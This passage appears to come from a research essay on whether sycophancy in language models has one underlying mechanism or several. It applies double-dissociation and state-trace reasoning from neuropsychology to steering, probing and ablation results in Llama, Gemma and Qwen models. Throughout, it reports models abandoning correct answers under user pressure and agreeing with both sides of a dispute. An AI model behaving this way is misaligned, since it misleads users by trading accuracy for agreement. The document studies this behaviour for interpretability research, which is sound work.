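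*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that a single steering direction can also reduce both sycophantic agreement and agreement with plain facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan asked the model to play a friend in a casual conversation and raised each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with both sides, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan built one vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, and added it at layer 8. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%, while agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a starting rate of 96%.

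Yet the activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces. Their similarity was 0.15 (0 is orthogonal, 1 is identical), compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations, and the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. So behaviors with distinct subspaces cannot necessarily be steered separately. Buchan's vector corresponds to *a* in the sketch above, and layer 8 is early enough that the two kinds of agreement are still aligned in most of the models Vennemeyer and colleagues examined. The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

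The selectivity Buchan found varied with the prompt. At a lower steering strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3% in the casual conversation and by 30% when the model was asked a neutral question. If Buchan had followed the usual practice of testing only the false side of each factual topic, the vector would have looked perfectly precise, because the model already hardly ever agreed that the Earth was flat.

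### Sycophancy and truth

Comparisons between sycophancy and truthfulness rely on the same kind of inference. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user doubts them. They trained probes throughout Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B and used each probe's weights as a steering vector. Probes on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering there barely helped. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked better, and the share of correct answers that flipped fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

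Genadi and colleagues then compared their sycophancy directions in Gemma with "truthful" directions that earlier researchers had found by probing for factual accuracy. The two directions within each head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and 32% of the 32 best heads for one were also among the 32 best for the other. Steering along the truthful directions made answers more accurate, but only steering along the sycophancy directions reduced the flips. They concluded that accuracy and resistance to pressure come from "related but distinct mechanisms."

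The steering results give that conclusion some support. The overlap figures give it less, because the overlap is "limited" only relative to a baseline, and it is larger than chance would typically produce. Gemma-3-4B has 272 attention heads, so two random sets of 32 would share about four, while these share about ten. Each head's output has 256 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. The measured cosine of −0.22 is therefore sizable, and a negative value is expected if sycophancy works partly against truth. The paper also acknowledges that the truthful directions came from single questions, while the sycophancy directions came from conversations with pushback. This difference in format may explain some of the distance between the directions.

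Pandey, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined model components and reached a conclusion closer to the opposite. In twelve models from five laboratories, the same small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judged the statement in isolation and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed almost the same, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets this as showing that the heads control deference, although the figures alone look like a dissociation between sycophancy and knowledge. Pandey also found that sycophancy and lying use the same connections between heads. Two behaviors could easily share the part of the model that detects an error and differ in what follows, in which case the question of whether they have the same mechanism has no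 single answer.

Genadi and colleagues also ran a transfer test within one subtype, though they present it as a check on generalization. They applied the steering vectors built on TruthfulQA to two other sets of factual questions, MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and ARC, which covers school science. In Gemma, the flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but barely changed on ARC, going from 52.4% to 51.5%. The behavior was the same in both cases, abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and hardly anyone would propose that Gemma has separate mechanisms for doing this on professional law questions and on school science questions.

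## Why did neuropsychologists rely on double dissociations?

The standard that Baez and colleagues took from Shallice is much older than Shallice's book. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) trace the standard to Bouillaud, a physician who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if something can disrupt either one alone. They credit the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber with the first clear working definition, in 1955. Teuber was trying to fix a weakness in a simpler kind of evidence, the single dissociation, in which one lesion ruins one task and spares another. Karl Lashley's work on rats had exposed that weakness 25 years earlier.

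### From one lesion to two

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, described the effects of destroying parts of a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Losing more than 15% of it, from any region, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%. So a rat missing 30% of its cortex could be normal on one maze and badly impaired on the other, yet hardly anyone would propose that rats have separate mechanisms for easy and hard mazes. Lashley's colleague Jacobsen found that monkeys that had lost their frontal or parietal lobes could still open simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches. Lashley concluded that one area can work at several levels of complexity, and that damage can remove the complex functions without disturbing the simpler ones.

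The rats also showed a dissociation with a different cause. Destroying the area striata, part of the visual cortex, abolished a learned habit of choosing by brightness and also impaired the maze habit. Destroying any other area of the same size impaired the maze habit too, but no injury elsewhere abolished the brightness habit. Rats did not need their eyes for the maze, because blinding trained rats left the maze habit intact. The brightness habit therefore depended on a small region, and the maze habit depended on a large region that included it. This matches one of the two explanations of one-way transfer between circuits, that one mechanism contains the other.

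*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs Teuber's argument about the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Damage to both lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve vision and not touch, or they may serve both, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Teuber called the second possibility a "hierarchy of function". To rule it out, he required a second patient, with a lesion in a different place, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The two patients together make a double dissociation.

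The second patient helps because each simple alternative is inconsistent with one of the two cases. If touch survived in the first patient only because it is harder to damage than vision, no lesion should ruin touch and spare vision. The same is true if everything touch depends on also serves vision. If everything vision depends on also served touch, the first patient should have lost both.

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who use brain-damaged patients to study the normal mind, later loosened the definition. They still required the reversed pattern of losses, but not that the lesions be in different places.

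### HM and KF

The memory patients HM and KF are a classic example of a double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forward and five backward. KF had damage to his left parietal lobe from a severe head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, and he also did badly with letters and words. But he performed normally on a test of long-term memory that involved learning new pairs of items.

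The dominant model of the 1960s held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted this model well, since long-term storage needed everything that short-term storage needed and something more, and he could have lost only the extra part. KF did not fit it, because his short-term memory was so impaired that little should have reached his long-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to Shallice that such a patient existed, he told her that it was "theoretically impossible". They published the case in 1969 and 1970, and opinion moved toward models with a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

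KF's single dissociation was enough to refute the old model, because it could not have occurred if the model were right. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) argues that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. Another patient, GR, similarly refuted a model in which readers had to turn print into sound before reaching its meaning. GR read "guilty" aloud as "hangman", getting the meaning roughly right but every sound wrong. Adding HM's case to KF's answers a different objection, that the ability to repeat digits may simply be easier to lose than the ability to learn pairs.

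Evidence could refute the memory model because the model specified which store fed which. The claim that sycophancy has one mechanism makes no comparable prediction until someone specifies the mechanism's parts and what should happen when each is damaged or changed.

Even a convincing double dissociation supports only the fairly modest conclusion that each ability uses at least one component that the other does not. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, gives the example of patients who can recognize objects but not faces, and others who can recognize faces but not objects. It would be unreasonable to infer that the two abilities have nothing in common, since both depend on the same early analysis of visual features. Two abilities can even share nearly all their components. Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who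 is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts, when there is one system with a small chemical difference somewhere in it.

### Three assumptions

Cognitive neuropsychologists need some assumptions to draw conclusions about the normal mind from patients with brain damage, and Davies sets out three. The first is modularity, the idea that the normal mind consists of components that work somewhat independently, like the parts of a stereo system. A module in this sense is a component that can be damaged independently of the others. In practice, researchers also have to assume that some modules occupy different places in the brain. If all modules were spread through the same tissue, almost any injury would harm all of them and no dissociation would appear. The absence of a dissociation is therefore weak evidence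 that two tasks share a mechanism.

The second assumption, subtractivity, is that damage can impair or delete components but cannot add new ones, so what remains works much as before. Patients may still find new uses for their remaining components, which can mislead researchers. Chater considers a person who normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If the right hand is disabled, the person can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left hand. If the legs are disabled, the person can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The two tasks doubly dissociate because their backup strategies differ, even though both normally use the same hand and legs.

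The third assumption, universality, is that all normal minds have the same architecture. People have the same components, though a component may work better in some people than in others. Without this assumption, nobody could combine the cases of HM and KF into one argument, because KF's preserved long-term memory would be evidence only about how KF's own memory had been organized.

### Proof or evidence?

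Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof". Other neuropsychologists soon made weaker claims. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the inference was logically insufficient, but in 1989 he defended it, writing that "it is a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that."

Shallice's book also lists systems that have no separate modules but can still produce dissociations when damaged. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites three of them: topographic maps, overlapping processing regions and coupled systems. A topographic map is a sheet of cells in which neighboring cells respond to neighboring points, as in the part of the cortex that maps the visual field. Shallice describes two patients with blind patches. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees perfectly at 15 but not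 at 9. Together they meet the definition of a double dissociation, but the cells for 9 degrees and those for 15 belong to one map and do the same job. A language model might likewise handle many kinds of disagreement with one continuous set of features. Damage to different parts of that set could then produce a double dissociation between disagreement about facts and disagreement about opinions without there being two mechanisms.

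In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) raised a more general doubt about whether any method could eventually settle on the right architecture as reports of more patients came in. He treated an architecture as a diagram of modules joined by arrows. He assumed that all normal people share one diagram, that injury only deletes parts of it, that every possible injury eventually turns up, and that a capacity fails if any part of its path is missing.

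Under those assumptions, researchers can learn a good deal from which capacities a patient keeps. For example, people can respond to a heard or written word by saying it or writing it down, which makes four capacities. If all four pass through one shared module, no patient can lose exactly one, because the other three together use the module and every arrow into or out of it. A patient who has lost only one would therefore show that the single-module diagram is wrong. Glymour focuses on which combinations of surviving capacities occur, and treats whether a combination counts as a single or double dissociation as a side issue.

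If injuries can be partial, mild damage to the shared module might remove only the capacity that demands most from it, producing the kind of patient who was supposed to be impossible. Glymour concluded that even simple versions of the problem look "hopeless" unless researchers already know which capacities demand most from each module.

Davies replies that this sets the wrong test. No experimental science has a procedure that leads from data to the one true theory, and in his view few neuropsychologists ever thought they had one. They were making an inference to the best explanation, in which evidence only has to shift the balance between rival theories. If T₁ is the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two systems, and DD the finding of a double dissociation, then

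Pr(T₂|DD) / Pr(T₁|DD) = [Pr(DD|T₂) / Pr(DD|T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The last ratio is how the theories compared beforehand. The one before it, the likelihood ratio, measures what the new evidence is worth.

Davies works through an example with invented probabilities, in a cartoon brain that has only two locations. The single system of T₁ is spread over both locations, and the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is then 0.001. Under T₂ there are even odds that the two systems are also spread out, which again gives 0.001, or that each has a location to itself. In that last case the chance is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 if they are in the same place. When nobody knows where the lesions are, the probability of a double dissociation under T₂ is

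½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255,

so the likelihood ratio is 25.5. A person who had thought two systems a hundred times less probable than one would still think them about four times less probable.

If scans show that the lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5, so Teuber's original requirement makes the evidence about twice as strong. This gain depends on the two patients' brains having the same layout. If the systems are as likely as not to have swapped places between the two patients, the ratio falls back to 25.5.

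Davies's account is the most defensible version of the argument. Applied to a transfer test, it assumes only that a tool built on one subtype would be less likely to fail on the other if the two shared a mechanism, not that it would be certain to work. The larger that difference in likelihood, the more strongly a failure suggests that the mechanisms differ. If tools often fail to transfer even between behaviors that share a mechanism, the likelihood ratio is close to one and a failure is weak evidence. The three-entry model shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

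The account also requires comparing an explanation with a fair set of rivals. Davies notes that when theories were only boxes and arrows, the diagram with two separate boxes often had no serious competitor. Simulations of damaged neural networks later provided some competing explanations. The best explanation must also fit the rest of the evidence, and Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, complained that neuropsychologists had relied too heavily on a few striking cases. Goldberg argued that strong dissociations are rare and that the effects of brain lesions, taken as a whole, fit a continuous, graded cortex better than a modular one.

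### From patients to language models

Researchers who study language models have replaced the lesion with several different tools, and each departs from the original argument in its own way.

| Evidence | Does it only remove something? | Do both halves of the test concern the same system? | What changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in two patients | Assumed | Assumed | The patients' abilities |
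| Two ablations in one model | Approximately | Yes | The model's behavior |
| Two steering vectors in one model | No | Yes | The model's behavior |
| Two probes on one model | It removes nothing | Yes | Only the probes' scores |

Ablation is the closest equivalent to a lesion, and in several respects it is better. A wound damages whatever brain tissue lies in its way, but a researcher can remove a single attention head, measure both behaviors, then restore it and remove another. Researchers can also choose what to ablate instead of waiting for patients with the right injuries. The intact model provides an exact baseline, anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment, and the model does not relearn lost skills between tests unless someone retrains it. The main reservation about subtractivity is that zeroing activations can do more than remove a part, as Hanna and colleagues warn.

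Repeatability also helps with a statistical problem. Bates and colleagues argue that how unusual a gap between two scores is depends on how strongly the two measures are correlated. If the correlation is strong, a patient with one middling score and one somewhat low score may be more unusual than a patient who is very bad at both. Estimating the correlation takes a large group of patients. In a language model, a researcher can make hundreds of random ablations of the same size and measure how often they impair one behavior much more than the other.

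Even exact lesions don't reveal the right components by themselves. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) damaged an electronic memory circuit of seven logic gates in every way they thought relevant. The circuit's two tasks were repetition, in which it passed on each incoming symbol, and rehearsal, in which it held one symbol and ignored any that followed. Five lesions destroyed only repetition, nine destroyed only rehearsal, and sixteen destroyed both.

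At best, the circuit divides into a part that lets input through or blocks it and a part that stores the current value, and both tasks use both parts. These results would naturally suggest a repetition module and a rehearsal module, perhaps with a switch to choose between them, but the circuit contains neither module. The double dissociation therefore suggests the wrong diagram and counts against the most accurate one. Chater and Ganis had complete knowledge of every lesion, so the error came from assuming that the circuit's parts would correspond to the names of the tasks, not from imprecise damage.

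Steering violates the second assumption because adding a vector puts activity into the model. Subtracting the vector also differs from a lesion, because it can do more than remove activity. If an activation has a component of 2 along the vector and the researcher subtracts 5, the result is −3, which the model may never produce by itself. Such an intervention can create a behavior as well as remove one, and it can change how undamaged parts work. Steering is more like electrical stimulation of the brain than like injury. Lashley and Jacobsen found that stimulating one point on an animal's motor cortex made its fingers extend. After they stimulated a distant point, stimulating the first one made the fingers flex instead, and it continued to do so for 55 minutes.

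An approach from the psychologist Saul Sternberg is a better model for steering, and it requires no damage. As Bergeron summarizes it, two processes are distinct if researchers can find one factor that changes the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Two selective steering vectors would meet this condition, but it is demanding because each factor must leave the other process unchanged. Baez and colleagues' vectors for Llama fail it, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' vectors for Qwen3-30B come much closer to meeting it.

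In a reply to Sternberg, Henson warns that additive factors, manipulations whose effects on a measurement add up, do not imply modules, even though modules may imply additive factors. Inferring separate modules from two selective steering vectors requires similar caution, as the sketch with separate signals for agreement and correctness showed.

The third assumption, universality, holds automatically when both interventions are on one model, which is an advantage over comparing HM with KF. Researchers can't assume it when they combine results from different models. An ablation in Gemma that spares opinion sycophancy and one in Llama that spares factual sycophancy would not form a double dissociation, because the two models may have different architectures in the relevant sense. The contrast that Baez and colleagues report between Gemma and Llama, if correct, is evidence against universality.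 Some features recur across models, such as the error-detecting attention heads that Pandey found in twelve models, but researchers have to establish this case by case, so finding two mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show that other models have them.

Probe results are the least like Teuber's evidence from patients. Training a probe doesn't change the model, which still agrees with users about facts and opinions exactly as it did before. When the factual probe fails on opinions and the opinion probe fails on facts, the four scores can look like those of two patients with opposite losses, but only the classifiers' performance has dropped. Two-way probe failure is therefore not a double dissociation in Teuber's sense, however large the drop.

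Probing is closer to brain imaging than to lesion studies, because a scan also records activity without disturbing it. Chater observes that different hot spots of activity for two tasks are no direct evidence of separate machinery, since the tasks may share all but a few components, or use the same components to different degrees. In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Machery (2012) argues that neuroscientists' inferences from function to structure are less well supported than neuropsychologists' inferences from dissociations. If that ranking carries over to language models, selective ablations and selective steering should be stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than probes that fail to transfer. For Llama, the steering results would then be the main evidence.

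## Can a difference in difficulty produce a dissociation?

One system can produce two opposite dissociations, depending on which scores researchers compare. Teuber's second patient therefore may not rule out the possibility that one task is simply harder than the other, as intended.

Davies quotes Shallice's simplest case, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are just harder to read, so nobody would infer separate systems for the two kinds of word. Shallice called this a resource artifact, a dissociation that arises in one system because two tasks need different amounts of the same resource.

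A resource here is anything that damage to the system reduces and whose loss never improves performance. A performance-resource curve plots performance against the amount of the resource that remains. The curve can be steep, shallow or bent, but it never slopes downward, and one system can have a different curve for each task.

### One system, two patients

Let r be the share of the resource that a patient has left. The score on Task II is 100r, so it declines steadily with damage. The score on Task I stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply, from 100 at r = 0.7 to 10 at r = 0.3. Patient A has r = 0.7 and patient B has r = 0.3.

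| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 100 | 70 |
| Patient B | 10 | 30 |

A does better on Task I and B does better on Task II. Many definitions would count these opposite dissociations as a double dissociation, but there is only one system, and B simply has more damage.

Shallice therefore compared the patients on each task, requiring A to score higher than B on Task I and lower than B on Task II. The example doesn't meet this requirement, because A also scores higher on Task II, by 70 to 30. No other pair of curves would meet it either, because with a single resource, the patient who has more of it does at least as well on every task.

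Even if each patient's better score is normal, the difference between the patients on each task also has to be statistically significant. Suppose 80 is the lowest normal score, A gets 100 on Task I and 79 on Task II, and B gets 10 and 81. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, but the two-point gap on Task II could be chance. If it is, one system would explain all four scores, provided Task II hardly depends on r.

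Even Shallice's requirement rules out only a single system with a single resource. Davies describes a system with two modules that both contribute to both tasks. Task I relies heavily on one module and Task II on the other, so partial damage to either module ruins performance on one task and barely affects the other. Two patients with damage to different modules then each do better than the other on one task, even though both tasks use both modules.

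### Ceilings and floors in steering experiments

An intervention can look selective merely because one of the two behaviors was already at its maximum or minimum rate. A model that already agrees with every true claim can't agree with more of them (a ceiling effect), and one that never agrees with false claims can't agree with fewer (a floor effect).

Vennemeyer and colleagues began their main steering test with genuine agreement at its ceiling and sycophantic agreement at its floor, partly as a side effect of keeping only questions to which the model knew the answer. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, the only direction in which each could move far.

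A single agreement dial would produce the same selectivity. Let b be the dial's setting and k the weight that the model gives to its own knowledge. The model agrees with a true claim with probability σ(b + k) and with a false one with probability σ(b − k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. With k = 5, the results are these:

| Dial setting b | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
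|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.03% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| +3 | 11.9% | 99.97% |

Turning the dial up from 0 raises sycophantic agreement by about 11 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.6, a ratio of about 18. Turning it down does the reverse. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a similar ratio at each layer of Qwen3-30B, and it averaged 23 for the sycophantic-agreement vector and 17 for the genuine-agreement vector. Other values of b and k would give other ratios, so this similarity isn't evidence that Qwen has such a dial. But the example does show that ratios of this size don't require two mechanisms.

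For this to work, each vector only needs some component along the dial, so the two can point in different directions. This also limits what Vennemeyer and colleagues could learn from a further test. They removed the other behaviors' subspaces from each vector and found that steering remained selective. But by layer 25 the two agreement directions are nearly at right angles, so removing one from the other barely changes it and can leave its component along the dial in place.

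The appendices add results for weaker steering in three models, but always in the same directions from the same baseline. Only the TruthfulQA test steers in both directions from a baseline where sycophantic agreement can rise or fall. A plot described below makes its results easier to interpret.

### What a single dial leaves unexplained

The simplest explanation for the praise results is that praise depends on something other than the dial. The starting point that hides side effects between the two kinds of agreement is a good place to detect a vector that turns the dial, because turning it up would raise sycophantic agreement and turning it down would lower genuine agreement. But the praise vector affected praise far more than agreement. The ratio of its intended effect to its largest side effect averaged 22 in Qwen3-30B and 37 in Llama-3.1-8B. A small turn of the dial could still go unnoticed,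 since moving b from 0 to 1 in the example adds only 1.1 points of sycophantic agreement.

A single variable for how strongly the model agrees also can't explain why probes separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues' classifier mislabeled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine. In late layers it mislabeled only 749. It almost never confused agreement with disagreement at either depth. Strength of agreement doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so the late layers must contain a second variable.

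That variable may just be the model's knowledge of whether the claim is true, which the dial formula already includes as the sign in front of k. A probe can separate the two kinds of agreement perfectly by reading that knowledge, even if steering changes only b. The probes therefore show that the model has more than a single dial, but not whether the steering vectors acted on anything besides that dial.

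### Reversed association

Psychologists have looked for a pattern that a single process could not produce. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that one process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed relying instead on what they called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define this as a pattern in which scores on both tasks rise between one pair of conditions, but one score rises and the other falls between another pair.

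The reason for wanting both comparisons is mathematical. Suppose one process with strength p determines both scores, so that t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p). Suppose also that each function is monotonic, meaning that as p increases it only rises or only falls. Then anyone who knows t₁ can work back to p and from there forward to t₂:

t₂ = g₂(g₁⁻¹(t₁)).

If performance on each of two tasks depends monotonically on the same underlying variable, then performance on one task is a monotonic function of performance on the other. In a state-trace plot, which plots one against the other across many conditions, all the points must therefore lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. A reversed association is impossible on such a curve, because it needs one pair of points that slopes up and another that slopes down.

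Shallice's requirement is less demanding, because it is met by any crossover, in which one patient does better than another on one task and worse on a second. That may be enough for brain damage, because losing a resource shouldn't improve performance on anything. Steering, however, might increase one behavior and reduce another by changing a single variable. Suppose a variable controls how much weight a model gives to reasons. Raising it might make the model give in less on facts, where the reasons are against the user, and more on opinions, where the user has offered reasons. A vector that raised this variable and another that lowered it would then produce a crossover, even though a plot of one behavior against the other would show a single falling curve. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a crossover alone rules out a single process only if all the functions relating that process to performance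 run in the same direction.

### Plotting two sycophancy rates against each other

To make a state-trace plot from steering data, a researcher applies the factual vector at several positive and negative strengths, does the same with the opinion vector, and measures both sycophancy rates at every setting. Each setting is one point on the plot, with the factual rate on the horizontal axis and the opinion rate on the vertical axis. Each vector traces a path through the point for the unsteered model. If both vectors act through a single internal variable, the two paths lie on the same curve, although one vector may shift the rates further along it at a given strength. If the paths separate, a single variable can't explain the results.

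The paths also have to overlap on at least one axis. Otherwise, as Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) point out in *State-Trace Analysis*, nobody can tell whether the two sets of points belong to one curve or two. Two vectors would have this problem if one only raised sycophancy and the other only lowered it.

Baez and colleagues' results for Llama show why the plot must show the rates and not just the sizes of the changes. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, while the opinion vector changed them by 11 and 59. Each vector had the larger effect on its own subtype, which resembles the crossover that Shallice required. The table gives two sets of invented rates that both match these sizes. Both sets start from Llama's unsteered rates of 34% and 44%, and each cell gives the factual rate and then the opinion rate.

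| Condition | One dial | More than one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Factual vector, lowest | 13%, 26% | 23%, 35% |
| Factual vector, highest | 35%, 45% | 45%, 54% |
| Opinion vector, lowest | 33%, 40% | 29%, 15% |
| Opinion vector, highest | 44%, 99% | 40%, 74% |
| No steering | 34%, 44% | 34%, 44% |

In the "one dial" column, a higher factual rate always goes with a higher opinion rate. The factual vector mostly turns the dial down, the opinion vector mostly turns it up, and the opinion rate is more sensitive than the factual rate at the upper end. In the other column, both vectors at their highest strengths raise both rates above the unsteered model's. But the factual vector produces more factual and less opinion sycophancy than the opinion vector, which completes a reversed association. The reported sizes can't exclude the "one dial" column, though its two lopsided vectors may look contrived.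 Baez and colleagues steered over a range of strengths, so their experiment could supply the missing data points.

A plot for Gemma would be less useful for testing whether a single variable controls sycophancy. Its two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so they would probably trace nearly the same path either way.

### A state-trace plot from TruthfulQA

Vennemeyer and colleagues' TruthfulQA results do include the rates. The table arranges them by how often Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims.

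| Vector and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| No steering | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Praise, −32 and +32 | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | 50.3% | 7.4% |
| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |

If a single underlying variable raised both kinds of agreement, the rate in the last column would never fall from one row to the next. It falls twice, from 6.0% to 5.3% and from 7.4% to 6.3%. Both rates rise together elsewhere in the table, so this is a reversed association, which counts against a single variable.

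The falls are small, though, at 0.7 and 1.1 points, and the table has no error bars. If the conditions were independent samples of 2,451 prompts each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. The true error is probably smaller because every condition used the same prompts. Steering with the praise vector, which should be unrelated to agreement, changed the two rates by only 0.2 and 0 points. But Vennemeyer and colleagues report the unsteered rate of genuine agreement as 6.2% in the table and 5.8% in their main text. This difference is unexplained and more than half as large as the smaller fall.

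The dial sketched earlier, with its σ curve, fits the results worse. Taking the rates at face value, a turn large enough to raise genuine agreement from 6.2% to 7.4% should have raised sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to about 54.5%, but it rose only to 50.3%. A dial with curves of another shape could avoid this prediction, but it could not explain the two reversals.

The second variable might be discriminability, a parameter in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments. Discriminability is how well a person tells two cases apart. The theory's other parameter is bias, the general readiness to answer yes. Agreeing with a true claim corresponds to a hit, and agreeing with a false one to a false alarm. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, note that bias moves hits and false alarms in the same direction. The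 agreement dial does the same. If only bias varied, the points would trace a single curve, the kind whose area AUC measures.

Qwen's points don't seem to lie on that curve. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector removed many false alarms and hardly any hits, so the model's agreement apparently came to depend more on whether a claim was true. This fits the earlier sketch with two general signals, one for agreeing and one for being correct. If the reversals are real, they are evidence against a single dial, but they don't show that sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism.

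### Can one process leave the curve?

The argument for a single curve depends on monotonicity, which excessive steering can easily break. A moderate dose of a vector may make a model more sycophantic, while a large dose makes its replies so garbled that it no longer clearly agrees with anyone. Kadlec and van Rooij give a simple formula that behaves this way. One process adds p to a score, but it also drives a second process that subtracts p². The total, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task keeps rising with p, plotting the two scores against each other shows a reversed association, even though p controls both. Kadlec and van Rooij use this example to show that the two processes behind a reversed association need not be independent.

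Monotonicity can also fail in an intact system. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) discusses a model of how people learn to sort objects into categories, in which a learner divides attention between two features. If only one feature matters, more attention to it always helps. If both matter equally, performance rises as attention to one feature increases, peaks when attention is evenly split, and then falls. Since changing one variable can produce a curve that rises and then falls, not every such curve is evidence of two variables.

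They recommend asking whether the points lie on any single curve, including one that changes direction. This is harder to tell with human subjects, because an experiment usually yields only a few points and the curve might bend between them. It should be easier with a language model, because researchers can try dozens of steering strengths with little effort.

Dunn and colleagues consider monotonicity a mild assumption. If nothing were known about how a score relates to what it measures, a rise in the score could mean that the underlying quantity had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They also think that a careful choice of measure can often prevent the problem. Bias, for instance, has a monotonic effect on hits and false alarms but not on the proportion of correct answers. For sycophancy, this is a reason to plot agreement with true and false claims separately rather than combine them into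 one accuracy score.

Even with suitable measures, changing one setting can affect several things inside a network. Yeates and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next symbol in sequences made of two symbols. In some sequences, the third symbol of every triplet matched the first, and in others it differed from it. They changed only the learning rate, from 0.15 to 0.4. The learning rate controls how much the connection weights change after each error. They then plotted learning of one kind of sequence against learning of the other at seven stages of training.

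They expected a faster learner to move further along the same curve. A single-layer network did this, and one straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance. But a simple recurrent network, which takes its previous internal state as part of its input, produced two separate curves. A single straight line fitted to both accounted for 94.6% of the variance, and adding the learning rate as a second predictor raised that to 98.1%.

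Yeates and colleagues attribute the difference to the recurrent network's two layers of adjustable weights and its feedback loop, whose relative contributions changed with the learning rate. They still accept that two curves indicate more than one process. But those processes may be parts of what most people would call a single system. That system may also produce one curve when an intervention affects all its processes equally.

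The result matters for language models, which have far more layers than this network. A steering vector's effects pass through many nonlinear steps, and two different vectors are unlikely to change everything downstream in the same proportions. Some departure from a single curve is therefore likely even if both kinds of sycophancy rely on mostly the same mechanisms. A small departure is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, though a large one at moderate strengths would be more persuasive.

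A single curve can also mislead, because two parameters that always vary in step will produce one. Dunn and colleagues describe such a case with bias and discriminability. They suggest trying other interventions, since it is unlikely that all of them would move both parameters in step.

Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019), in *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*, warn that existing methods assume the two measures are independent, and that ignoring any dependence between them can bias the result. Steering experiments that reuse the same prompts should account for such dependence.

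### Variables are not systems

Ashby (2014) made the most sweeping criticism in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, arguing that models with one varying parameter and models with several can both generate any type of state-trace plot, as can single-system and multiple-system models. If so, a plot alone would not support any conclusion about the number of varying parameters or systems.

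The disagreement has since narrowed. In the 2022 paper with Bamber, who introduced the method in 1979, Ashby called it the best available way to count the parameters that vary across tasks. The conditions they require are weak, mainly that small changes in a parameter cause small changes in performance and that no two parameter settings give the same results. But they maintain that the method can't count systems. They define a system so that any change to it that affects one task also affects the other. They prove that a model with one system and a model with several can produce exactly the same plot, unless that plot contains perfectly horizontal or vertical stretches.

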